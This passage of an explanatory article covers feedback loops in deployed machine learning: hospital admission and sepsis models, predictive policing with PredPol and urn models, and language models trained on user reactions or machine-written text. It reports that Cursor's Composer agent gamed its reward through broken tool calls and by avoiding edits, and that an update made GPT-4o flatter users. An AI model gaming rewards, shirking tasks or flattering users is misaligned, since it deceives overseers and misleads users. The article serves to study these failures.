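Retraining works better when the model didn't cause the changes in the data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts from emergency triage whether a patient will need admission. From 2018 to 2023, its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. The original model got worse mostly between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic. Unlike Vaid and colleagues' models, this one was tested for changes in patients and hospitals rather than for the effects of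 its own warnings.

In practice, it is difficult to know which kind of change has occurred. Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by machine-learning predictions, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* His group also advises developers to simulate their updating strategy separately at each hospital. A strategy that works where doctors ignore most alerts might fail where they act on nearly all of them.

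### Wrong predictions that become diagnoses

A death is hard to record wrongly, but many medical labels are diagnoses, which depend on a clinician's judgement. If a clinician accepts a model's wrong diagnosis, the error enters the record and becomes a training label for the next model. Adam, Chang and colleagues studied unintended feedback loops between clinical models and their future data in *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare* (2020) and *Error amplification when updating deployed machine learning models* (2022).

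Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain disease. A model flags 120 patients, of whom 80 have it and 40 don't, and misses the other 20. Clinicians correct half of the model's mistakes and accept the rest, so 20 patients without the disease are recorded as having it, and 10 with the disease are recorded as not having it. Measured against these records, the model's precision is 83% instead of 67%, and its recall is 91% instead of 80%.

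The next model trains on these 30 wrong labels and may repeat the mistakes. If clinicians again correct only half of them, the errors can persist through repeated retraining. Misplaced trust thus makes an inaccurate model look better, unlike effective treatment, which makes an accurate model look worse. A reviewer who diagnoses a sample of patients without seeing the model's predictions could distinguish these two effects.

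### Sepsis models and the doctor's own suspicion

Clinicians can also influence a model's data without having seen its predictions. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders a blood culture to test for bacteria. If a model uses these orders as inputs, it may predict sepsis accurately only because the doctor already suspects it.

To examine this timing problem, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, on 77,000 adults hospitalized at University of Michigan Health, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model appears accurate if the evaluation includes predictions made after patients have been tested or treated for sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors*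 (2024). By then, the warning may come too late to help.

Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that the model's accuracy was 62% when the evaluation used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Its accuracy was 53% when the evaluation used only predictions from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. These figures correspond to the AUC, so guessing would give 50%. Epic replied that other organizations had studied the model in hospitals with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

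The doctor's suspicion affects the model's inputs even if the hospital shows the score to no one, so this isn't a feedback loop in itself. It would become one if a high score led the doctor to order a blood culture and the model then used that order as further evidence of sepsis. The records of a hospital that uses the model may contain both orders prompted by the doctor's own suspicion and orders prompted by the score. To tell them apart, the hospital has to log when each clinician saw a score as well as when they ordered the test.

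Early treatment can also prevent a positive label when no model prompted it. Many sepsis models take their labels from a standard definition called Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. If early treatment works, some patients may never meet the definition, and a model will be trained on their records as examples of patients who were not developing sepsis.

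### Evidence from working hospitals

In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* reported that feedback loops that amplify bias had not yet appeared in healthcare, although researchers had noted them in predictive policing. Evidence is lacking partly because hospitals have been slow to adopt machine-learning models. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* argues that the loops may partly explain the slow adoption, because a model has difficulty accounting for its own effect on treatment.

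Some evidence suggests that a model's warnings can meaningfully change patient outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of deployed models, includes a 2024 study by Boussina and colleagues of hospital patients at the University of California San Diego. The study compared 705 days before the hospital introduced a sepsis model with 145 days afterwards. The in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and compliance with the recommended set of treatments rose by 5 percentage points. The study had no control group, so other improvements in care during those years could explain some or all of the difference.

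If the model did cause the fall in mortality, 19 of every 1,000 sepsis patients survived because of it. The hospital's records do not distinguish these patients from the other survivors.

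## Crime forecasts: patrols that generate the records used for the next forecast

Some police departments use software that forecasts where crime is most likely, and send patrols there. PredPol, the best-known program, divided cities into boxes 500 feet on a side and listed the riskiest ones for each shift. Officers patrolled them when they weren't answering calls. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method, which comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. For each box,

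expected crimes per day = μ + the sum of θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) over the past crimes in the box,

where t is today and tᵢ is the day of past crime i. μ is the box's usual rate, θ is how many further crimes each crime leads to on average, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. With θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, a burglary adds 0.02 crimes a day at first and half as much a week later.

A police department can record only the crimes it knows about. If a patrol finds a crime in a box, the forecast for that box rises, and officers are more likely to patrol it again.

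### Reported and discovered crime

Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Many victims do not report crimes to the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a US survey in which victims had reported 63% of robberies but only 38% of simple assaults.

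Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries and 100 drug deals. Residents report 60 burglaries in each district and no drug deals. The police send 90 patrols to the first district and 10 to the second, and one patrol in five discovers a drug deal. The records then show 60 burglaries in each district, but 18 drug deals in the first and two in the second. Crimes that police discover themselves have selective labels, meaning that they are recorded only if an officer is there. The burglary records don't depend on where the patrols go, because victims can call the police.

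### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (*To predict and serve?*, 2016) chose drug crime for their study of Oakland, California, because health surveys provide an estimate of drug use that doesn't come from the police. They combined a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as areas outside them.

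Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged areas already over-represented in those records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. This disparity came from the existing records, which were made before any forecast had influenced a patrol.

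To simulate the feedback loop, "To Predict and Serve?" (Lum and Isaac, 2016) assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, compared with a run without the extra crimes.

This was a simulation, and Motherboard reported that Oakland's police had rejected predictive policing. The 20% figure for extra discoveries was an assumption, so the result shows how the algorithm would respond to them but doesn't estimate how many there would be.

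One objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. She adds that the simulated loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimate. Even if the records were representative at first, the extra crimes police discover in the targeted areas would make them unrepresentative.

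### Two districts and one officer

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain the loop with an urn. In their model, a police department has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, marked with the district where it happened. Every day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball for that district. This first version of the model leaves out crimes reported by residents.

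Let p be B's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the probabilities that a visit to each district uncovers a crime. The department adds a ball for B only if the officer goes there and finds something, so the expected number of new balls per day is

- (1 − p) × λ_A for district A
- p × λ_B for district B

If the two crime rates are equal, the new balls divide between the districts in the same proportion as the old ones on average, so p does not tend towards 50%. It settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, p is equally likely to settle at any value from 0% to 100%.

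Now suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues want to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4% of them. When p is 50%, B gets 52.4% of the new balls. This raises p, so B gets more visits and an even larger share of the new balls. When p is 80%, that share is 81.5%. B's share of the new balls is always above p, and they prove that B's share of the patrols approaches 100%.

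The urn can take extremely long to get close to that limit. Ignoring random variation, B's total grows by a factor of 12.6 whenever A's grows tenfold. If each district starts with ten balls, B has 61% of the balls by the time A has 1,000, but B doesn't reach 90% until the urn contains more than 300 billion. A small difference in crime rates therefore wouldn't produce a runaway loop in any real city that used this rule and kept all its records.

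Patrols concentrate in one area faster when incident rates differ more between areas and when the model discards old records sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, using Lum and Isaac's data. They estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. Each record in the simulation had a 1% chance of being deleted after every round, much as PredPol drops old records. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the first area.

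If the department instead always patrolled the district with the most records, the other would get no visits, like the underrated video that a recommender never shows.

Reports from residents limit the problem because they come from both districts every day. If reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols. That is still above its 56.7% share of crime, but far below the 100% it would get from discoveries alone.

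### Discarding some of the discoveries

To correct the urn, the department draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new one only if the second ball is for the other district. It therefore keeps a discovery in B with probability 1 − p and a discovery in A with probability p. The expected number of new balls per day becomes

- (1 − p) × λ_A × p for district A
- p × λ_B × (1 − p) for district B

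Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so the new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B wherever the patrols go. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in B and 100 in A, and finds a crime on 10% of the days in each district. The officer then discovers 90 crimes in B and 10 in A. The department keeps 10% of the discoveries from B and 90% of those from A, which leaves nine for each district.

The department also discards 82 of its 100 records. It could instead keep them all and weight each crime that officers discover in inverse proportion to the probability of a patrol in that district. Either way, every district needs some chance of being patrolled. The department also has to record whether an officer or a resident first brought each crime to its attention, because the correction applies only to crimes that officers discover.

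Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm by filtering only its inputs. In 300 year-long simulations, the corrected forecasts varied widely around the right division of patrols. The simulations assumed that patrols discover crime at its true rate. If officers search people more readily in one district, the correction will recover the rate of discoveries but not the rate of crime.

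### The developers' reply and the Los Angeles trial

According to Akpinar and colleagues, PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of a rival program, HunchLab, said their crime data came from victims. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler argue that any feedback loop in reported crime would send patrols to places where residents ask for help. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

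They support their case with data from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers got a map with 20 boxes to patrol. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know who or what had picked them. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

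The share of arrests in each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on days when the algorithm chose the boxes, but there were about twice as many arrests inside the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this increase to the higher crime rate in those boxes, since arrests per crime were the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

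The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not cause a large immediate change in who was arrested. But the analysts' maps may themselves have been racially biased, and the trial had no group without targeted patrols. Arrests made up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, so the results don't show whether stops and searches changed.

The design was even less suited to detecting a feedback loop. Because the two methods alternated by day in the same divisions, crimes recorded on the algorithm's days could influence the analysts' later maps, and vice versa. A gradual distortion would therefore have affected both groups. To measure it, the police would have had to use the two methods in separate areas and keep separate records for months or years. The trial also couldn't test Lum and Isaac's scenario, because its forecasts didn't use drug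 crime. If arrests had been an input, the doubling inside the boxes would have raised later forecasts there.

### How patrols changed the records in one city

Jabri's working paper *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) studied a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to choose the boxes. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the original list of crimes but no longer sent them to officers. Jabri compared these unsent boxes with the ones officers had received before the change, adjusting for recent crime.

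Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30% of the average. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, roughly equal to their average. Officers may have heard the shots themselves, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. The evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased was weaker.

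The direction of the loop therefore depends on the crime. A burglary forecast can be self-defeating, because patrols deter burglars and leave fewer burglaries in the next training data, just as repairs leave fewer machine failures. A forecast based on gunshot calls, which PredPol used as an input in this jurisdiction, can be self-fulfilling. This is evidence from a working deployment that forecasts changed the records used for later forecasts, but Jabri had no data on where officers went and did not measure how much the later forecasts changed.

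A department can weaken the loop by forecasting crimes whose records depend little on patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh whose target offences were chosen partly for this reason. According to Akpinar and colleagues, officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols there, so arrests could hardly have distorted the data.

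### Victims who don't call the police

Relying on victims' reports doesn't remove all bias. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 residents. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of people who had been victims of a crime within half a year ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported it ranged from 13% to 33%. The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of simulated crimes and had it choose 50 of the city's one-kilometre squares each day.

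When the model was trained on all crimes, it selected about the right number of squares in each district. Training it only on reported crimes led it to select a fifth as many squares as it should have in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported the crime, and 26% too many in Kennedy, where 28% did. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to be selected.

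Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate roughly corrected how many squares the model chose in each district, but often not which ones. Correcting the choice of squares would require a reporting rate for each square, and surveys rarely have enough participants to estimate rates even for whole districts.

Patrols had no effect on crime or reporting in this simulation, so the bias arose without a feedback loop. Retraining wouldn't remove it, because the new reports would have the same gaps. The bias also doesn't always favour the same groups. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research finding that victims reported assaults between Black people more often than other assaults, so police records don't necessarily understate crime in Black neighbourhoods.

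*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. Analysts could use an unusual pattern to decide where to look, but not to determine how many crimes are missing from the records.

### After PredPol

Few outsiders have been able to study these programs because the companies did not publish their raw data (The Markup, 2021). Reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo found an exposed cloud folder through the Los Angeles police website and used it to analyse 5.9 million PredPol predictions made for 38 US agencies over nearly three years.

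Several departments had already dropped the software. Motherboard reported that Milpitas, in California, stopped working with PredPol in 2014 and that nearby Richmond later cancelled its contract. Los Angeles stopped using the software in 2020, and Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

Some of its engineers went to SoundThinking, which sells ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning program that grew out of HunchLab. SoundThinking also makes ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire with microphones. Its alerts don't require an officer or a caller nearby, but they cover only the neighbourhoods where a city has installed the microphones.

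## Language models: training on users' reactions and on machine-written text

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a large collection of text, much of it from the web. To make an assistant such as ChatGPT, they train it further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers. A deployed assistant can change all of these data. Developers can turn users' reactions to its answers into scores for training the next version. Users also publish text that the assistant wrote, which later models may be trained on, and developers use model-written answers as training examples.

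### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on good answers from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

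In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, seeking users' approval at the expense of good answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

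The update generally did well on offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of those that OpenAI used for deployment measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

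The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting the problem because their measures also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a more agreeable model gets both a higher reward in training and a better test result.

OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback may have combined with other changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data, to make the model sycophantic. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. It said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

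Two changes that each shift a quarter of the weight from the main signal to user feedback could pass separate tests but cause flattery together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has a quarter of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.675. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70.

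OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode is still good evidence that training a deployed model on users' reactions can go wrong. It is weaker evidence about repeated retraining, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. With further rounds, people who disliked the flattery might have stopped using ChatGPT, leaving only those who enjoyed it to rate responses, but nobody observed this.

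### Retraining every few hours at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor, retrains its models on users' reactions far more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. All figures for Cursor here are the company's own.

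Jain illustrates the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor lets the model's choices vary randomly, observes the rewards, and makes the choices with higher rewards more likely, so it doesn't have to calculate p.

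This method, called policy gradient, requires data from the version of the model being trained. Once Cursor updates the model, the existing data come from an older version, so the company deploys the new one and collects fresh reactions. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor creates this direct feedback loop deliberately, and the random variation in the model's suggestions provides some exploration. But if training has made a useful kind of suggestion extremely rare, Cursor will get few reactions that could make it more common again, as with a video that a recommender hardly ever shows.

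According to Jain, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor gives no absolute numbers, but if both changes are relative, accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790. Nearly all of the benefit would be fewer unwanted suggestions. Cursor wanted this because unwanted suggestions disturb people while they work.

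A model can also achieve a high acceptance rate by suggesting only what is easy. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that the original version of its coding assistant, Copilot, aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that focusing heavily on this measure could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes the size of a suggestion into account.

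### When the coding agent avoided its penalties

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse, and deploys it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

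In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how closely the reward resembles the first two measures. If it resembles them closely, those gains show that training increased what it rewarded, and are weaker evidence that the code got better.

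Cursor also found two ways Composer exploited its reward in production. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent called a tool, such as a file reader, incorrectly. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task. An attempt with correct tool calls then earns −0.4 on average, whereas a broken call effectively earns 0 because the example is discarded. Training therefore made broken calls more common on tasks where the agent was likely to fail. This is an unusually clear example of a direct loop, because the model's output determined whether its own failure entered the training data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

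In the other exploit, Composer started asking users to clarify their requests instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Cursor noticed the decline in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. A reward of 0 for doing nothing is useful for Tab because making no suggestion is often the right choice, but the same rule rewards an agent with a job to do for avoiding it.

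Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are a bigger risk in live training than in simulated tasks but also easier to discover, because real users notice when an agent doesn't do its work. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls but less convincing for exploits that users enjoy, as the GPT-4o update showed. Jackson and colleagues add that a higher reward means a better model, provided the reward captures what users want.

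Companies can also have people review users' feedback before it affects the reward. Cognition, which develops the coding tool Windsurf, says that feedback from production drives its training runs. For example, its engineers noticed that their agent had no efficient tools for finding where code defines or uses a name, so they built the tools and then retrained the model. An engineer in this process has a chance to catch an exploit, but may share the users' blind spots.

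### How model collapse works

Language models can also reshape their training data without user ratings, when the text they write is used to train later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each model trains on text from the one before. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

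Rare cases can disappear even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences sampled at random from the previous model's output. The chance that the first sample doesn't contain the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the fact is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. After ten generations, the chance that the fact is gone is about 84%.

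For numbers that follow a bell curve, Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation estimates the mean and variance from a sample of fixed size, the variance converges to zero with probability 1. This happens even though the estimates are correct on average, because errors multiply from one generation to the next. For example, if the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half each time, after two generations it is 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 0.25 times the original, with equal probability. The average is still the original variance, but three of the four outcomes are below it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that collapse should be judged by what happens in a single sequence of training runs, since a company can't afford to train many sequences and average them.

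Real models add further errors, because a network may be unable to represent the distribution or training may not find the best parameters. To measure the combined effect, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next, for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34.

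When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about English church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. A penalty meant to prevent repetitive text made the later models even worse.

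### Adding data instead of replacing it

One objection, suggested by that 10%, is that web pages from before ChatGPT still exist, and developers don't have to discard them whenever new text appears. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in every generation with adding each generation's output to everything collected so far. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The error on test stories increased from one generation to the next when the data was replaced, but stayed the same or fell when it accumulated.

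Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the result. The researchers therefore tested replacing the old data with purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

They explain the difference with a linear model, in which each generation fits a line to data from the previous line plus random noise. With replacement, every generation adds as much new error as the first. With accumulation, the newest data in generation n are only 1/n of the total, so their noise moves the line 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. The table gives the approximate squared error as a multiple of the first generation's.

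| Generation | Replace, same size | Replace, growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

This is a strong argument against the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it depends on the errors being random. If every model also makes the same systematic mistake, such as slightly overusing a phrase, then under accumulation generation n adds 1/n of that mistake. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, though very slowly. Something similar may have happened when Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested models that generate images of faces. Even with accumulation, the test error rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. They leave the cause to future research.

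TinyStories is also an odd stand-in for human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. The experiment shows that accumulating data preserves whatever the first dataset contained, but these simple stories contain few of the rare facts and unusual styles that collapse would remove first.

### Taori and Hashimoto's calibration condition

An earlier paper, *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), examines systematic errors when a dataset grows each round by m examples labeled by people and k examples labeled by the current model. Its example is a set of photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, in which nothing visible distinguishes the two. A model that always gives the most likely label calls every new photo a nurse. If it adds 300 photos to 300 correctly labeled ones, the share labeled nurse rises from 67% to 83%. A model that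 labels a random two thirds of the new photos as nurses makes more mistakes about individual women, but the share stays at 67%.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of its models' output differs from the bias of their training data by no more than a small amount δ. "Bias" can be any measurable feature, such as the share of nurses. They prove that if δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the output never drifts from the human data by more than

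δ × (m + k)/m.

The formula comes from finding the drift at which the data stop changing. In the long run, human labels make up m/(m + k) of the data and have no drift. The rest are model labels, which have the drift of the data plus δ. The drift of the data therefore settles at δ × k/m, and the model's drift at δ more than that. If δ is two percentage points and models label half of the new examples, the limit for the model's drift is four points. If they label 80%, it is ten. Without any new human labels there is no limit, which fits the slow but endless growth of a systematic mistake when data accumulate.

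In an experiment with images of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs, the share labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new data. Accuracy improved because there were more data. In the relevant photos of activities such as cooking, the people were female in about 70%, but the first model labelled 90% as female. The formula gives no useful limit for such a large δ, and the share labelled female reached 97% after 16 rounds. It reached 95% even when people labelled half of the new photos.

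For text, how much repetition grows over successive rounds depends partly on how the model chooses words. Using GPT-2, Taori and Hashimoto compared beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation, with nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the likelier tokens. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average number per output had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, but from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the theoretical limit because beam search isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. Training the model for five times as long reduced the final figure to 0.8, but it also raised perplexity on new text from 32 to 599, so it isn't a practical fix.

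Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, which probably made their models narrow faster than sampling would have. But beam search can't be the whole explanation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues used random sampling and their models still got worse when they replaced the data. Those models got worse faster at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens and so made the samples less varied.

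### Current training practice

Researchers disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) points out that the same results can show collapse under one definition and not under another. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, including error that grows without limit, variety that shrinks to nothing, and the loss of particular kinds of real data. In the experiment with faces, for example, accumulation greatly slowed the growth of error, but the missing glasses would still count as collapse under the last of these definitions.

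A theoretical paper, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), studies networks of models that learn from one another. Collapse depends on whether a model can receive data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of its own. A model can train entirely on machine-written text without collapsing if the model that wrote it learned only from stable sources. The share of machine-written text in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of risk unless the developer also knows where that text came from.

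Developers now produce much of this text on purpose. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, a report on Composer 2.5, Cursor trained that version on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, a model removes a feature from working software, and the agent has to write it again. The software's own tests check the result, so this feedback doesn't come from a language model's rating of the code. Shumailov and colleagues warn about indiscriminate use of generated data, and this use is much more selective. But the selection can be wrong too, and the report says that using more synthetic tasks led to new ways of exploiting the reward.

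Collecting text without knowing its source is closer to the collapse experiments. The problem predates ChatGPT. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers had started watermarking the company's machine translations because they worried that its translation model would train on them.

The collapse experiments described here used small models in laboratories, so they don't show how severe collapse would be in a commercial assistant. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, so size alone may not protect such an assistant.

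### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a milder effect of reusing machine-written text, a growing habit in its deployed models of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was strongest when users chose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. If mentions are counted per response, a Nerdy response was nearly 80 times as likely as any other to mention goblins.

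The source of the creature words was a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words, and found that the signal tended to score the answers containing them higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions. Some answers from training runs were then used as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model launched without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

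In Taori and Hashimoto's terms, the reward made the model's output differ from its training data, and fine-tuning put that difference into the next dataset. Developers who train an assistant to prefer some answers over others make it uncalibrated by design, so the question is whether the added preferences are the ones they intended.

OpenAI did not publish a version of GPT-5.5 trained without these examples, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from reused text and how much from the reward itself. The reused text came from training runs, not from users' conversations or the web. OpenAI reports that one habit spread, not that the model generally lost variety or accuracy, so this was not collapse as Shumailov and colleagues use the term.

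In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding assistant, Codex.

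## Why monitoring and validation miss these loops

OpenAI could count the goblins once someone there had noticed them. Most feedback loops change something harder to count, such as the loans a bank never made or the machines a crew repaired before they failed. Teams look for problems by monitoring a deployed model's inputs, predictions and results, usually on a dashboard with alarms. They also validate each new version on data it was not trained on. Both methods rely on recorded data, which a feedback loop changes.

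### Six readings at one bank

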